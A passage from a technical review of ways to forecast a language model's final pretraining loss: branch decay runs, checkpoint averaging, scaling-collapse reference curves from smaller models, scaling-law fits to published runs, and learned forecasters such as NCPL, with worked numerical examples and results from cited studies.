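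A shortcut that uses less compute is to run one early branch, measure how far its loss falls below the constant-rate curve, and subtract that amount from an extrapolation of the curve. It fails in this example because the decay lowers the loss by less than 0.02 nats at step 7,500 but by 0.065 at step 60,000, so the forecast would be about 0.05 nats too high. Ajroldi and colleagues also found larger drops in longer runs. A fit through several end points accounts for at least part of this growth.

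Unlike the example, real branches have noise in their losses. With end points at 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 steps, the fit turns independent errors in the three losses into a forecast error about three times as large. If the branches end at 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 steps, with the last a fifth of the way through the run, the factor is about seven, so errors of 0.002 nats would become 0.014 nats in the forecast. Branches from the same run share much of their training, so some of their errors may cancel. More branches would also reduce the forecast error, and early ones take little compute.

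Some evidence suggests that a power law is the right curve to use. Hu and colleagues fitted both a power law and an exponential to the decayed end points of their 36-million-weight model, and the power law fitted better. This comparison supports the curve's shape but does not measure how well early branches would have predicted later ones.

Fitting the Multi-Power Law instead requires only one branch, but the forecast then depends on the formula correctly describing how the drop in loss builds up over thousands of steps. A developer who fits only the end points of branches needs to assume only that the final losses of finished runs follow a power law.

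### Whether decay changes the order of runs

A developer who only wants to choose between runs could skip the branches if the decay didn't change how the runs rank. Topollai and Choromanska (2026) tested this in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, a study of warmup length. They trained a 100-million-weight model with six peak learning rates and up to five warmup lengths for each. They branched the runs into a 5,000-step linear decay at five points in training, and 128 branches finished.

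The runs compared had the same peak learning rate but different warmups. In the table, a pair's order is preserved if the run with the lower loss before the decay also had the lower loss after it. The last column gives the largest increase in loss after the decay, in nats, from choosing the warmup that was best before the decay instead of the one that was best after it.

| Step at which the decay began | Pairs preserved | Peak rates with the same best warmup | Largest penalty (nats) |
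|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.0000 |
| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 3 of 6 | 0.0047 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0088 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0028 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 5 of 6 | 0.0001 |

The decay preserved the order of 202 of 223 pairs (91%). The best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 cases, and in the other eight it was longer after the decay. Most mistakes would have raised the loss only slightly, but 0.0088 nats is about as large as some of the gains researchers report for better schedules. The decay was the same length everywhere, so at the last branching point it took only 4% of the run. A longer decay might have changed more of the order there.

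These results do not extend to runs with different peak learning rates. Decay changed which peak learning rate came out best in the OpenEuroLLM runs, so a developer choosing one needs the short decay branches.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses such branches to compare eight training configurations. For each, it takes the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and decays the learning rate over about 20% as many steps as the constant phase had taken. This requires only one branch per configuration, but it assumes that the best checkpoint before the decay would also be the best after it.

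Even a perfect branch shows only how runs would rank if they ended at the branch point. In a 60-million-parameter model with a high peak learning rate of 0.005, Topollai and Choromanska found that the best warmup was 768 steps when they measured the loss at step 8,000, but 30,000 steps at step 128,000. A long warmup slows early training but lowers the loss much later. A developer planning a long run would therefore have picked the wrong warmup from branches at step 8,000, even though those branches would have ranked the short runs correctly.

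Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula for the effect of warmup, using losses from the first 32,000 steps at a constant learning rate, and used it to choose a warmup length for 128,000 steps. Runs with the chosen warmups had final losses averaging 0.003 nats above those with the best warmups tested, compared with 0.014 nats for a fixed warmup of about 1,000 steps.

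## Averaging checkpoints in place of a decay run

A branch decay run requires extra training. A developer can get a similar estimate without it by averaging the weights of checkpoints that the main run has already saved. This method, called checkpoint averaging or merging, needs storage and a little arithmetic.

### Why an average resembles a decayed model

Checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate share their progress along the shallow directions of the loss surface. If they are saved far enough apart, their noise in the steep directions is nearly independent, so averaging them partly cancels the noise and keeps the shared progress. In a bowl-shaped loss, averaging k such checkpoints reduces the extra loss from this noise to 1/k of its previous level.

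The earlier example with ten steep directions and one shallow one illustrates this. At a learning rate of 0.1, the losses after 10,000 steps are:

| Model | Shallow direction | Noise in the steep directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | 0.135 | 0.263 | 0.398 |
| Average of 4, saved 100 steps apart | 0.139 | 0.066 | 0.205 |
| Average of 10, saved 100 steps apart | 0.148 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
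| Average of 10, saved 1,000 steps apart | 0.361 | 0.026 | 0.388 |
| Real decay: rate cut to 0.01 for the last 1,000 steps | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.187 |

One of the averages beats the real decay. But older checkpoints are less far along in the shallow direction, so an average lags behind the latest checkpoint there. With 1,000 steps between checkpoints, this lag cancels nearly all of the gain. Very close spacing doesn't work well either, because neighboring checkpoints share much of their noise. Averaging four checkpoints saved five steps apart would remove only 42% of the noise, instead of the 75% it would remove if their noise were independent.

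### From averaging weights to a decay shape

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, worked out which decay a given average imitates. WSM stands for warmup-stable and merge, a schedule in which the learning rate never decays and an average replaces the decay. Take four consecutive checkpoints, θ₀ to θ₃, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the changes in the weights from each one to the next. With equal weights,

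average = θ₀ + ¾d₁ + ½d₂ + ¼d₃

because three of the four checkpoints include the change d₁, two include d₂ and one includes d₃. A run that made the same moves from θ₀ at 75%, 50% and 25% of the learning rate would end at the same place, so an equal average imitates a linear decay.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a decay schedule to checkpoint weights. To scale the three changes between checkpoints by w₁, w₂ and w₃, the developer gives the checkpoints weights of 1 − w₁, w₁ − w₂, w₂ − w₃ and w₃, from oldest to newest. The square-root decay, 1 − √x, scales the changes by about 0.50, 0.29 and 0.13, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13. The oldest checkpoint gets the most weight because this decay lowers the learning rate quickly at the start.

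Some projects use the same name for a different average. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with "1 − √" weights that favor the newest ones. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, these weights imitate a decay that starts slowly and ends steeply. The averaged model was still stronger than any of the six checkpoints.

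Any such match is approximate, because an average can only rescale the steps that the run took at the full learning rate. In a real decay, smaller steps take the weights to different places, where the gradients also differ.

### ByteDance's experiments

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (ByteDance, 2025) tested averaging on models trained with constant-then-decay schedules. The dense models, which use all their weights for every token, had 411 million to 70 billion weights, and the mixture-of-experts models had 7 billion to 200 billion.

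During the constant phase, averaging checkpoints raised scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 31.1% to 36.6% for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3% to 61.6% for one with 100 billion. The largest dense model's score rose from 50.6% to 57.9%. These gains are only 9 to 12 problems each, but scores on most other benchmarks improved too.

To compare averaging with a real decay, the team split the 13-billion-parameter model's run in two at 1.4 trillion tokens. They trained one branch at a constant learning rate and the other with a decaying one, each for another 250 billion tokens. Averages of the constant branch's checkpoints scored well above both models at first, and later scored about the same as the decayed model. The early comparison is unfair because the decaying model's learning rate was still high. The later tie is better evidence that an average can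 replace a decay, but it comes from one split of one model and concerns benchmark scores, not loss.

The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters to 8 billion for 13 billion parameters and 80 billion for 100 billion parameters. The team usually averaged ten checkpoints, so the window for the 100-billion-parameter model covered 720 billion tokens. At the end of training, an average of 15 checkpoints scored nearly a point higher than an average of three.

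Averaging over long windows lowered scores early in training. At 204 billion tokens, the average of ten checkpoints spaced 16 billion tokens apart scored below the latest checkpoint alone. The oldest checkpoint had been trained on only 60 billion tokens. Weighting recent checkpoints more heavily worked best at this stage, but the choice of weighting mattered little later in training.

*Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) reports results from averaging pairs of checkpoints of the Chinese model Baichuan2. The average of the checkpoints at 1,980 and 2,200 billion tokens scored 56.65% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, compared with 54.98% for the later checkpoint alone. The average of the checkpoints at 220 and 2,200 billion tokens scored 25.26%, about what guessing among four answers would give.

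### Averages compared with real decays

Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison much later in training. They took a 16.3-billion-parameter model that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then trained it on another 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data, both with and without decay. The best equal-weight average of checkpoints scored 63.95 across the benchmarks, the best square-root-weighted average scored 64.06, and the best checkpoint from the decay run scored 62.67. They tried several window lengths for the averages, which gave averaging more chances to produce a high score.

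The averaged model, however, had a higher loss than the decayed model, at 0.697 compared with 0.675. This gap of 0.022 nats matters when forecasting the final loss, because the whole decay lowered the loss by only about 0.07 nats in the 60,000-step example. An averaged model can therefore match or beat a decayed model on benchmarks and still overestimate the decayed model's loss.

The researchers' most useful test for forecasting took place during the run. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, they started a learning-rate decay of 100 billion tokens and compared the resulting model with an average of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion. The two models' benchmark scores were close at every point. Averaging avoided the 500 billion tokens of training that the five decays used.

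The length of the window mattered more than the number of checkpoints averaged. Longer windows generally helped, with diminishing returns. Within a window of 80 billion tokens, the average of 16 checkpoints scored 63.63, the average of eight scored 63.78, the average of four scored 63.36 and the average of two scored 62.77. A single checkpoint scored 60.33.

### Reading a very long run

*Nemotron 3 Super* used checkpoint averages to track the quality of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model over 25 trillion tokens of training. The team saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and averaged those from the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best of the three averages scored 2 to 4 points above the latest checkpoint on the mean of 12 benchmarks. This slightly overstates the gain, because the best average was chosen using the same benchmarks.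 The paper estimates that decay runs would take 16% of the pretraining compute, assuming two runs of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion.

Averaging checkpoints can also make progress easier to see in benchmark scores. *MaP* (2025) used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how steadily scores rose during training. The correlation is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than all earlier ones. Averaging four checkpoints raised it from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE, a reading test, and from 0.07 to 0.39 on MATH, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU.

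Once the actual decay of Nemotron 3 Super began, the gap between the averages and the latest checkpoints shrank until it had almost vanished by the end. In tests on a smaller, 30-billion-weight model, averages beat decays of about 500 billion tokens, but not decays of 1 or 1.5 trillion. NVIDIA's team concluded that averaging works best as a substitute for a short decay, and that a long decay can match or beat averaging. An average from the middle of a run like this one would therefore tend to underestimate the finished model's performance, even after allowing for the training still to come. The team nevertheless chose an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as its final base model.

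Averaging also helps less after a decay because little noise is left to remove. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) tested 22 averages of checkpoints from during and after the decay of a 30-billion-weight model. The average that ranked best overall raised German accuracy from 80.10% to 80.34% but lowered English accuracy from 77.39% to 77.28%. The team kept the single checkpoint. The gains at ByteDance came from averaging checkpoints at a high constant learning rate, so this result doesn't contradict them.

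### Measured agreement, and a forecast from averages

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoint averages with decayed models across many run lengths. They studied a later stage of pretraining, in which a model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens continues training on sequences of 32,768. They measured perplexity separately on words that are hard to predict without distant text and on words that can be predicted from nearby text alone.

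The experiments used a model with 245 million weights (not counting embeddings) and combined five lengths of ordinary pretraining with five lengths of the long-sequence stage. For each of the 25 combinations, they compared a run with a linearly decaying learning rate to one with a constant rate. The measure of agreement was Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if the paired values are equal, so a constant offset lowers it even when the two series rise and fall together. The average of the last four constant-rate checkpoints closely matched the decayed model on both kinds of words. The last constant-rate checkpoint alone had higher and noisier perplexities.

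In a larger model with 1.22 billion weights, averaging lowered the mean perplexity on the long-range words from 2.284 to 2.210, a drop in loss of about 0.033 nats. Spacing the four checkpoints up to five times further apart changed the result by only about 0.005 nats. The constant learning rate in this stage was a tenth of the peak rate in ordinary pretraining, so averaging had less noise to remove than in a typical constant phase.

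Qiao and colleagues also used the averages to forecast the rest of the larger model's run. They computed 24 of them over about 100 billion tokens and fitted

log perplexity = B/D^b + C

to the early ones, where D is the number of tokens in this stage and B, b and C are fitted. This is the same kind of fit as a power law through the end points of branch decay runs, but the points require no extra training. Fits to the first sixth, third and half of the run all gave reasonable forecasts of the rest. The shortest fit had only four points for three unknowns, so noisy points could easily have ruined it. The forecast is for an averaged model at the end of the run, and it applies to a decayed one only if the two continue to match.

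### Correcting the averaging weights

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, tried to correct for the steps that a decayed run would have taken from different places. Their method, quadratic-accurate merging, gives the exact result for a quadratic bowl without batch noise. Suppose that training at the full rate multiplies the distance from the best weights by t between one checkpoint and the next. At a fraction w of the rate, it multiplies the distance by 1 − w + wt. The linear decay in the four-checkpoint example therefore multiplies it by

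(0.25 + 0.75t)(0.5 + 0.5t)(0.75 + 0.25t) = 0.094 + 0.406t + 0.406t² + 0.094t³

The checkpoints lie at 1, t, t² and t³ times the starting distance, so averaging them with the four coefficients as weights reproduces the decay. If t is 0.5, this average leaves 41% of the starting distance, as the decay does, while an equal-weight average leaves 47%. But the coefficients concentrate the weight on the middle two checkpoints, which cancels less noise. If the noise in the four checkpoints is independent, the weighted average leaves 35% of the loss caused by noise, compared with 25% for equal weights.

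No choice of averaging weights can make the match exact in general, because the saved checkpoints don't always determine where a decay run would end. Wang and colleagues proved that two different loss surfaces can produce identical checkpoints even though decaying the learning rate would lead to different endpoints on them.

The corrected weights were compared with those of WSM on two public models, with 3 and 9 billion parameters. On windows of about 0.4 trillion tokens, the corrected weights did worse in 21 of 36 comparisons, usually by a small margin. They did better in 28 of 36 on windows of 0.8 to 0.9 trillion tokens, and in 29 of 36 on windows of about 1.5 trillion. The largest gains, of more than 30 points in math, came from a case in which the WSM average failed to generate text normally. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the corrected weights with a linear decay shape still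 beat the best WSM average by 1.6 to 2.1 points on the two longer windows.

Another set of averaging weights with the same center and spread scored slightly higher on GSM8K than the corrected weights. Concentrating the weight within a long window may therefore matter more than the exact formula. Wang and colleagues did not train decayed models for comparison, so we can't tell from their scores which average comes closer to a real decay.

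## Using smaller runs to complete a larger run's curve

Branch decay runs and checkpoint averages estimate how good a model would be if its training ended now, but they don't directly show how much the remaining tokens will add. A much smaller model can help estimate that, because a developer can train it through its whole schedule, including the decay, with a tiny fraction of the large run's compute. If the two loss curves have the same shape, the developer can use the end of the small curve to predict the end of the large one.

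### Curves that coincide

Shikai Qiu and colleagues found a shared shape of this kind in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They measured time as the fraction x of the planned run, from 0 to 1, and rescaled the loss:

ℓ(x) = [L(x) − L₀] / [L(1) − L₀]

L(x) is the loss after a fraction x of the run, L(1) is the final loss, and L₀ is the floor estimated from a scaling law. Every rescaled curve ends at 1, and a value of 1.4 means the loss is 1.4 times as far above the floor as it will be at the end. A model's training length is compute-optimal if no other model size would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. When every model trained for its compute-optimal length, the rescaled curves nearly coincided. Qiu and colleagues call this collapse, a term from physics.

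Their transformers had about 10 to 80 million weights. Some predicted small gray images pixel by pixel, and others predicted the characters in records of chess games. They also trained simpler networks, without attention, to reproduce an artificial mathematical function. They trained none of the models on ordinary text. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) later found collapse in models that generate images from captions, though they compared it with random variation in only three models of up to 250 million weights.

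Qiu and colleagues judged how tight the collapse was by comparing the spread of the rescaled curves across model sizes with the spread of one model's loss across random seeds. At a constant learning rate, the two spreads were about equal. When the learning rate decayed to zero, they found what they call supercollapse, in which the rescaled curves of different models agreed more closely than the unscaled curves of one model trained with different seeds, in some cases for the last half of the run.

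Dividing each loss curve by its own final value cancels most of the noise from the run's random seed late in training. A run whose loss is 1% too high at 80% of training because of its seed will probably still be nearly 1% too high at the end. The division leaves only the noise that enters after that point, and a low learning rate keeps it small. A forecaster can't do this division in the middle of a run, because the final loss is still unknown.

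### Why power laws give one shape

At a constant learning rate, the loss curves closely followed the form of the Chinchilla law. In suitable units for the number of weights N and the number of tokens D, this is

L = L₀ + D^(−a) + N^(−b)

Compute is proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when

a × D^(−a) = b × N^(−b)

At the end of every compute-optimal run, the data term is therefore b/a times the size term, however large the model is. After a fraction x of the run, the data term is x^(−a) times its final value, and the size term is the same as at the end. Dividing gives

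ℓ(x) = [(b/a) × x^(−a) + 1] / [(b/a) + 1]

Model size cancels out. If a and b are both 0.35, the rescaled loss a fifth of the way through training is 1.38 for every model. Runs that all last the same multiple of the compute-optimal length, such as twice or ten times, also share a curve, but the curve is different for each multiple.

If the run length grows too quickly with model size, the balance between the two terms shifts and the curves separate. In the chess experiments, the curves no longer collapsed when Qiu and colleagues let the number of tokens grow as N^1.2 instead of N^1.02. The same happened in the simpler networks when the researchers used one learning rate for every width instead of adjusting it. The separation was visible even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical, so a developer can use collapse to check whether the settings are scaling properly.

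Learning-rate decay makes the loss curves deviate from this formula, but it can change them all in the same way. In the image experiments, the ratio of gradient noise to the loss above the floor was nearly the same for every model size at a given fraction of the run. Lowering the learning rate therefore removed about the same share of that loss from each model.

### Three settings that must match

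*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on text, using about 600 loss curves from models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Curves from models of different sizes collapsed onto one another if the runs had the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter and optimizer timescale.

The curve flattens earlier in runs with more tokens per parameter. If 20 tokens per parameter is compute-optimal, the power-law formula with both exponents at 0.35 gives a constant-rate run at that ratio a rescaled loss of 1.38 after a fifth of training. At 200 tokens per parameter, the rescaled loss is 1.23. The longer run has made more of its total progress by then, so its remaining tokens lower the loss less.

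The timescale comes from weight decay, a setting of the AdamW optimizer that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. (It has nothing to do with learning-rate decay.) The shrinking gradually erases old updates, so the current weights are roughly an average of recent ones. With learning rate η and weight-decay strength λ, the average covers about 1/(ηλ) steps. Bergsma and colleagues express this as a share of the run:

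τ = 1/(ηλT) = B/(ηλD)

T is the number of steps, B the batch size in tokens and D the total number of tokens. If η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the average covers about 10,000 steps, so τ is 0.2 in a run of 50,000 steps.

In models with 610 million weights, changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had the same effect on the curve's shape whenever it changed τ by the same amount. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, more of the drop in loss came late in the run if τ was small. The explanation, from a noisy quadratic model, is that a smaller τ means a shorter average, which cancels less of the batch noise and leaves more for the falling learning rate to remove.

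The same group had earlier found that the best τ depends on the number of tokens per parameter but not on model size. So a developer who trains a family of models with the same number of tokens per parameter, and tunes τ well, will match all three settings. Bergsma and colleagues did this for Celerity, a family of five models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The curves collapsed tightly at 80. At 20 they differed a little early on, probably because warmup took up different shares of the runs.

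### Whether to subtract the floor

Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing each curve by its final loss, without subtracting the floor, L₀. Forecasters therefore don't have to estimate the floor, but the result is hard to reconcile with the power-law explanation. The floor makes up a larger share of a big model's loss, so the same relative progress above the floor should look smaller in a big model.

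As a rough illustration of the problem, suppose that models with 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters train at a constant learning rate on 20 tokens per parameter, and that the refitted Chinchilla law holds throughout. After a fifth of training, the small model's loss is 1.19 times its final loss, and the large model's is 1.08 times. If the floor is subtracted from each loss first, the ratios are 1.41 and 1.40, which is close to a collapse. Qiu and colleagues also found that the collapse failed unless they subtracted a value near the floor.

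The real text models showed no gap nearly as large as 1.19 against 1.08, and Bergsma and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Until someone explains it, we know only that plain division worked for particular models and schedules, and it could fail at larger sizes.

### Reading off the final loss

To forecast a large run's final loss, the developer first trains a small model, of perhaps 100 million weights, with the same schedule, tokens per parameter and τ as the large run. Dividing the small model's loss curve by its final loss gives the reference curve. The developer then trains the large model for part of its run and divides its partial loss curve by different candidate values for the final loss. The forecast is the value that makes the result best fit the same part of the reference curve.

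Here is an example with invented numbers. The small model finishes at 3.200 nats, and the large model has completed 30% of its run.

| Share of run | Small model's loss | Reference (loss ÷ 3.200) | Large model's loss | Implied final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.872 | 1.210 | 2.908 | 2.403 |
| 20% | 3.776 | 1.180 | 2.829 | 2.397 |
| 25% | 3.712 | 1.160 | 2.786 | 2.402 |
| 30% | 3.664 | 1.145 | 2.746 | 2.398 |
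| 100% | 3.200 | 1.000 | not yet known | |

The last column divides the large model's loss by the reference value. The forecast is the average of the four results, 2.400 nats. The last-value forecast would be 2.746. Using several points reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't help if the reference has the wrong shape. If its values from 15% to 30% are all 1% too high for the large model, the forecast will be about 1% (0.024 nats) too low.

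Suppose a second large run uses stronger weight decay and so has a smaller τ. It needs its own reference curve, which is at 1.165 after 30% of training. If the second run's loss is 2.770 at that point, its forecast final loss is 2.770/1.165, or 2.378 nats. Its current loss is 0.024 nats higher than the first run's, but its forecast final loss is about 0.02 nats lower. If two runs share a reference curve, the forecast ranks them in the same order as their current losses, so alignment can change the choice between runs only when their curves have different shapes.

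The small runs take very little compute. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model with a thirtieth of the parameters trains on a thirtieth of the tokens, so its full run takes about a nine-hundredth of the compute.

A developer with many old small runs may not need new ones. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula that produces a reference curve for any τ and number of tokens per parameter. Leaving out two small constants that keep it stable at the ends of the run, it is

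ℓ(x) = x^(−m) + b × η(x)^q

divided by its own value at x = 1. Here η(x) is the learning rate as a share of its peak, and m is fixed at 0.05. The number b follows a power law in τ, and q follows one in tokens per parameter. They fitted it only to schedules that fall linearly to zero.

### Forecasts for larger models

Bergsma and colleagues fitted this formula to 112 curves from models with 111 million weights and tested it on the curves of larger models. For seven runs with 3.3 billion weights, the mean absolute error over the last 80% of training was 0.54% of the final loss, or about 0.013 nats if the final loss is 2.4. For 102 runs with 610 million weights, the error was 1.07%, and it rose to 3.03% when they ignored τ and tokens per parameter and used a single shape for every run.

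These figures measure how well the formula matches the shape of a finished curve. Bergsma and colleagues had divided each real curve by its known final loss, so the formula and the curve had to agree at the end. They tested forecasts of the final loss separately, on four sets of partial runs. Alignment was much more accurate than the last-value forecast in three sets, but in the fourth it failed badly for a model with 1.7 billion weights and a very large batch of 8,064 sequences. That run's loss was noisy for the first 60% of training, and the noise pulled the curve away from the reference even after smoothing.

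They also used the forecasts to choose a weight-decay strength. For a model with 1.7 billion weights and 20 tokens per parameter, the setting with the lowest forecast loss after 30% of training ended with almost the same loss as the best setting. For a model with 3.3 billion weights and 30 tokens per parameter, 10% of training was enough. Picking the run with the lowest current loss also worked early on at 3.3 billion weights, but it failed at 1.7 billion. The sweep at 3.3 billion weights had at most five runs, so the 10% figure comes from a single easy choice. Still, training five runs to 10% and finishing only one takes as much compute as 1.4 full runs, instead of five.

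Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, help to explain why weight decay makes it unreliable to rank runs by their current loss. They divided the learning rate by the overall size of the weights to get an effective learning rate. When two runs of the same model had the same effective rate at every step, their losses typically differed by about 0.0025 nats, even if their actual learning rates were very different. Runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.011 to 0.016 nats apart. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, which raises the effective rate, so a run with more weight decay can have a higher loss at first and a lower loss later.

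Bergsma and colleagues had mixed results with alignment in sweeps over batch size. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, alignment beat picking the current leader only after 40% of training, while for one with about 610 million it found the best batch size from the start. When they adjusted the weight decay to keep τ the same for every batch size, the runs stayed in the same order throughout, so a developer could have stopped them at 25% of training without making any forecast.

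### Finding a fault in a run

A reference curve can also show that a run has gone wrong. During the original training of the 1.8-billion-weight Celerity model on 234 tokens per parameter, the smoothed loss suddenly rose more than 90% of the way through the run. Bergsma and colleagues compared the run's rescaled curve with that of the 500-million-weight model and found that the two began to separate at about 60%. From then on, the larger model's loss was still falling, but more slowly than the smaller model's curve implied it should.

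To make this comparison without knowing the final loss, they estimated it as the value that best aligned the two curves between 25% and 50% of training. This made any later separation between the curves easy to see.

The separation had begun when the job restarted on a different set of machines. The team therefore ruled out repeated data late in the run and tested different batch sizes. They traced the fault to a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only when the machines processed certain numbers of sequences at once. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the separation, the curve followed the reference closely. They seem to have found where the separation began only after the late rise. A developer watching the comparison during the run could have saved up to 30% of the run, about 127 billion tokens.

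### Fitting one law to many published runs

A developer can also reuse the fitted constants of a scaling law instead of the shape of a curve. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected losses recorded at a total of 1.9 million training steps from 485 published models in more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT and OLMo. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws of the Chinchilla form, usually to a family's smaller models, and used them to predict the loss of its largest model.

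Fits to whole loss curves treated every mid-run checkpoint as a finished model trained on that many tokens, even though the learning rate had not finished decaying. They still predicted the largest model's loss better than fits to the ends of runs alone. The best fits typically had an error of about 4%, compared with an average of 18% from assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one.

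The fit had to exclude the beginning of training, when losses often spike or rise, because the formula can't describe this behavior. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, excluding the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

The same method works within a single run. The number of weights is constant, so the fit only has to estimate how the loss falls with more data. Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss can generally be estimated from about the first third of its training, and they recommend this approach to anyone with enough compute to train that far. With less compute, a developer can take the effect of model size from another model family's scaling law and fit the rest to one smaller model. This predicted the loss of OLMo's model with 7 billion weights to within 1%, using checkpoints from its model with 1 billion.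 For OPT's model with 175 billion weights, the error was 37% using a model with 8.7 billion weights and 15% using one with 30 billion.

A forecast with a 4% error can reveal the effect of a large change in data or design, but that error is large for a run in progress. By the refitted Chinchilla law, after a third of its training, a model like Chinchilla would lower its loss by about another 0.04 nats from the remaining data. If learning-rate decay lowers the loss by a further 0.05 nats, a forecast that the loss will stay at its current value is about 4.4% too high. A forecast with a 4% error would barely beat it. The effect of the decay is also smaller than a 4% error, which may be why Choshen and colleagues could leave out the learning-rate schedule without obvious harm.

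Others have had less success with mid-run checkpoints. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, compared fits to final checkpoints with fits to all checkpoints and fits that left out the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. The extra checkpoints sometimes made the fitted law more stable, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues kept the schedule, batch size, peak learning rate and number of steps the same across models with 50 million to 1 billion weights. One formula then fitted all their loss curves with an average error below 2%, though this was the error in fitting finished curves, not in forecasting unfinished ones.

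### When the small run misleads

Meta's Llama 2 models are an example of runs whose settings don't match. All of them trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which is 286 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 29 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Their optimizer timescales also differed, and Bergsma and colleagues found that their rescaled curves did not collapse. The difference in tokens per parameter alone would make the smallest model a poor guide to the largest. Its curve flattens too early, so a forecast based on it would underestimate later progress and predict too high a final loss.

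Constant-then-decay schedules are harder to handle. The small run could provide an estimate of the late drop in loss that the large run hasn't reached yet, but only if decay reduces the loss by the same proportion at every size. Ajroldi and colleagues saw larger drops in bigger models. Matching the timescale and the tokens per parameter might remove that difference, but the text models in *Scaling with Collapse* were trained with either a constant learning rate or a linear decay, so they don't show whether it would.

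Runs on different data can have similar curves, as long as each run's data mixture stays fixed. At 20 tokens per parameter, the Celerity curves roughly matched those of the group's earlier models, which had a different data mixture, vocabulary and sequence length. But every run used a fixed mixture and saw each text only once. Many developers switch to better data near the end of training, and a reference curve from a run without that switch won't include its effect.

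Repeating the switch in the small run might restore the match for some data. Aligning losses on a fixed set of held-out text would still be safer, because training loss also changes when the new text is easier to predict. The held-out losses of four Celerity models trained with 80 tokens per parameter also collapsed onto a shared curve, except at the first few checkpoints. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss departed from the shared curve late in training, even without a change in data, because they improved too much on the training text. Their held-out loss stayed close to the forecast.

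## Forecasters trained on past runs, and language models as forecasters

Open projects have published the logs of thousands of training runs. Each log pairs a run's settings with the training curve they produced, so a forecaster can learn from many logs how settings affect the curve, without a hand-written formula. Researchers have tried this with models trained on logs and with general-purpose language models, which can also read a text description of the run.

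### Predicting the loss from the settings

The Chinchilla law uses only model size and number of tokens, so it gives a well-tuned run and a badly tuned one the same forecast. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, trained a forecaster to predict the difference. For each pair of model size and token count in their data, they took the run with the lowest final loss, and they fitted the Chinchilla formula to these best runs. Their forecaster, NCPL, then learned the gap between the formula and the real outcome of every run:

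forecast = Chinchilla fit (size, tokens) + predicted gap (all settings)

NCPL is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, fine-tuned to output one number. Its input is the run's settings, including the network's shape, the optimizer, the peak and final learning rates, the schedule, the weight decay and the batch size. It receives no part of the run's curve, so it can forecast before the run starts.

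The logs came from two collections. Marin, an open project that builds language models, compared many optimizers over a wide range of settings and provided 2,549 usable runs. StepLaw, a study of hyperparameters, varied only the learning rate and batch size and provided 2,581. Zhang and colleagues trained NCPL on runs of models with up to 430 million weights. They tested it on other runs in that range and on larger models with up to about 1.2 billion weights. The table gives mean absolute errors in nats. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is a standard method for this kind of data.

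| Collection | Models tested | Chinchilla fit | XGBoost | NCPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Same size range | 0.0566 | 0.0188 | 0.0109 |
| Marin | Larger | 0.0240 | 0.0325 | 0.0168 |
| StepLaw | Same size range | 0.0704 | 0.0095 | 0.0097 |
| StepLaw | Larger | 0.0440 | 0.0246 | 0.0223 |

On the larger models, NCPL's error is 30% lower than the Chinchilla fit's for Marin and 49% lower for StepLaw. This comparison somewhat overstates NCPL's advantage, because a formula fitted to the best runs will predict badly tuned ones poorly. For Marin, fitting a separate Chinchilla formula to each optimizer lowers the error on larger models to 0.0211, and NCPL's error is only 20% lower than that. When only two settings vary, as in StepLaw, decision trees predict about as well as a language model.

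Still, an error of about 0.02 nats is small for a forecast made without seeing any of the run. A second version of NCPL predicts the loss at any step, and its average error over the larger models' loss curves was 0.036 nats for Marin and 0.042 for StepLaw.

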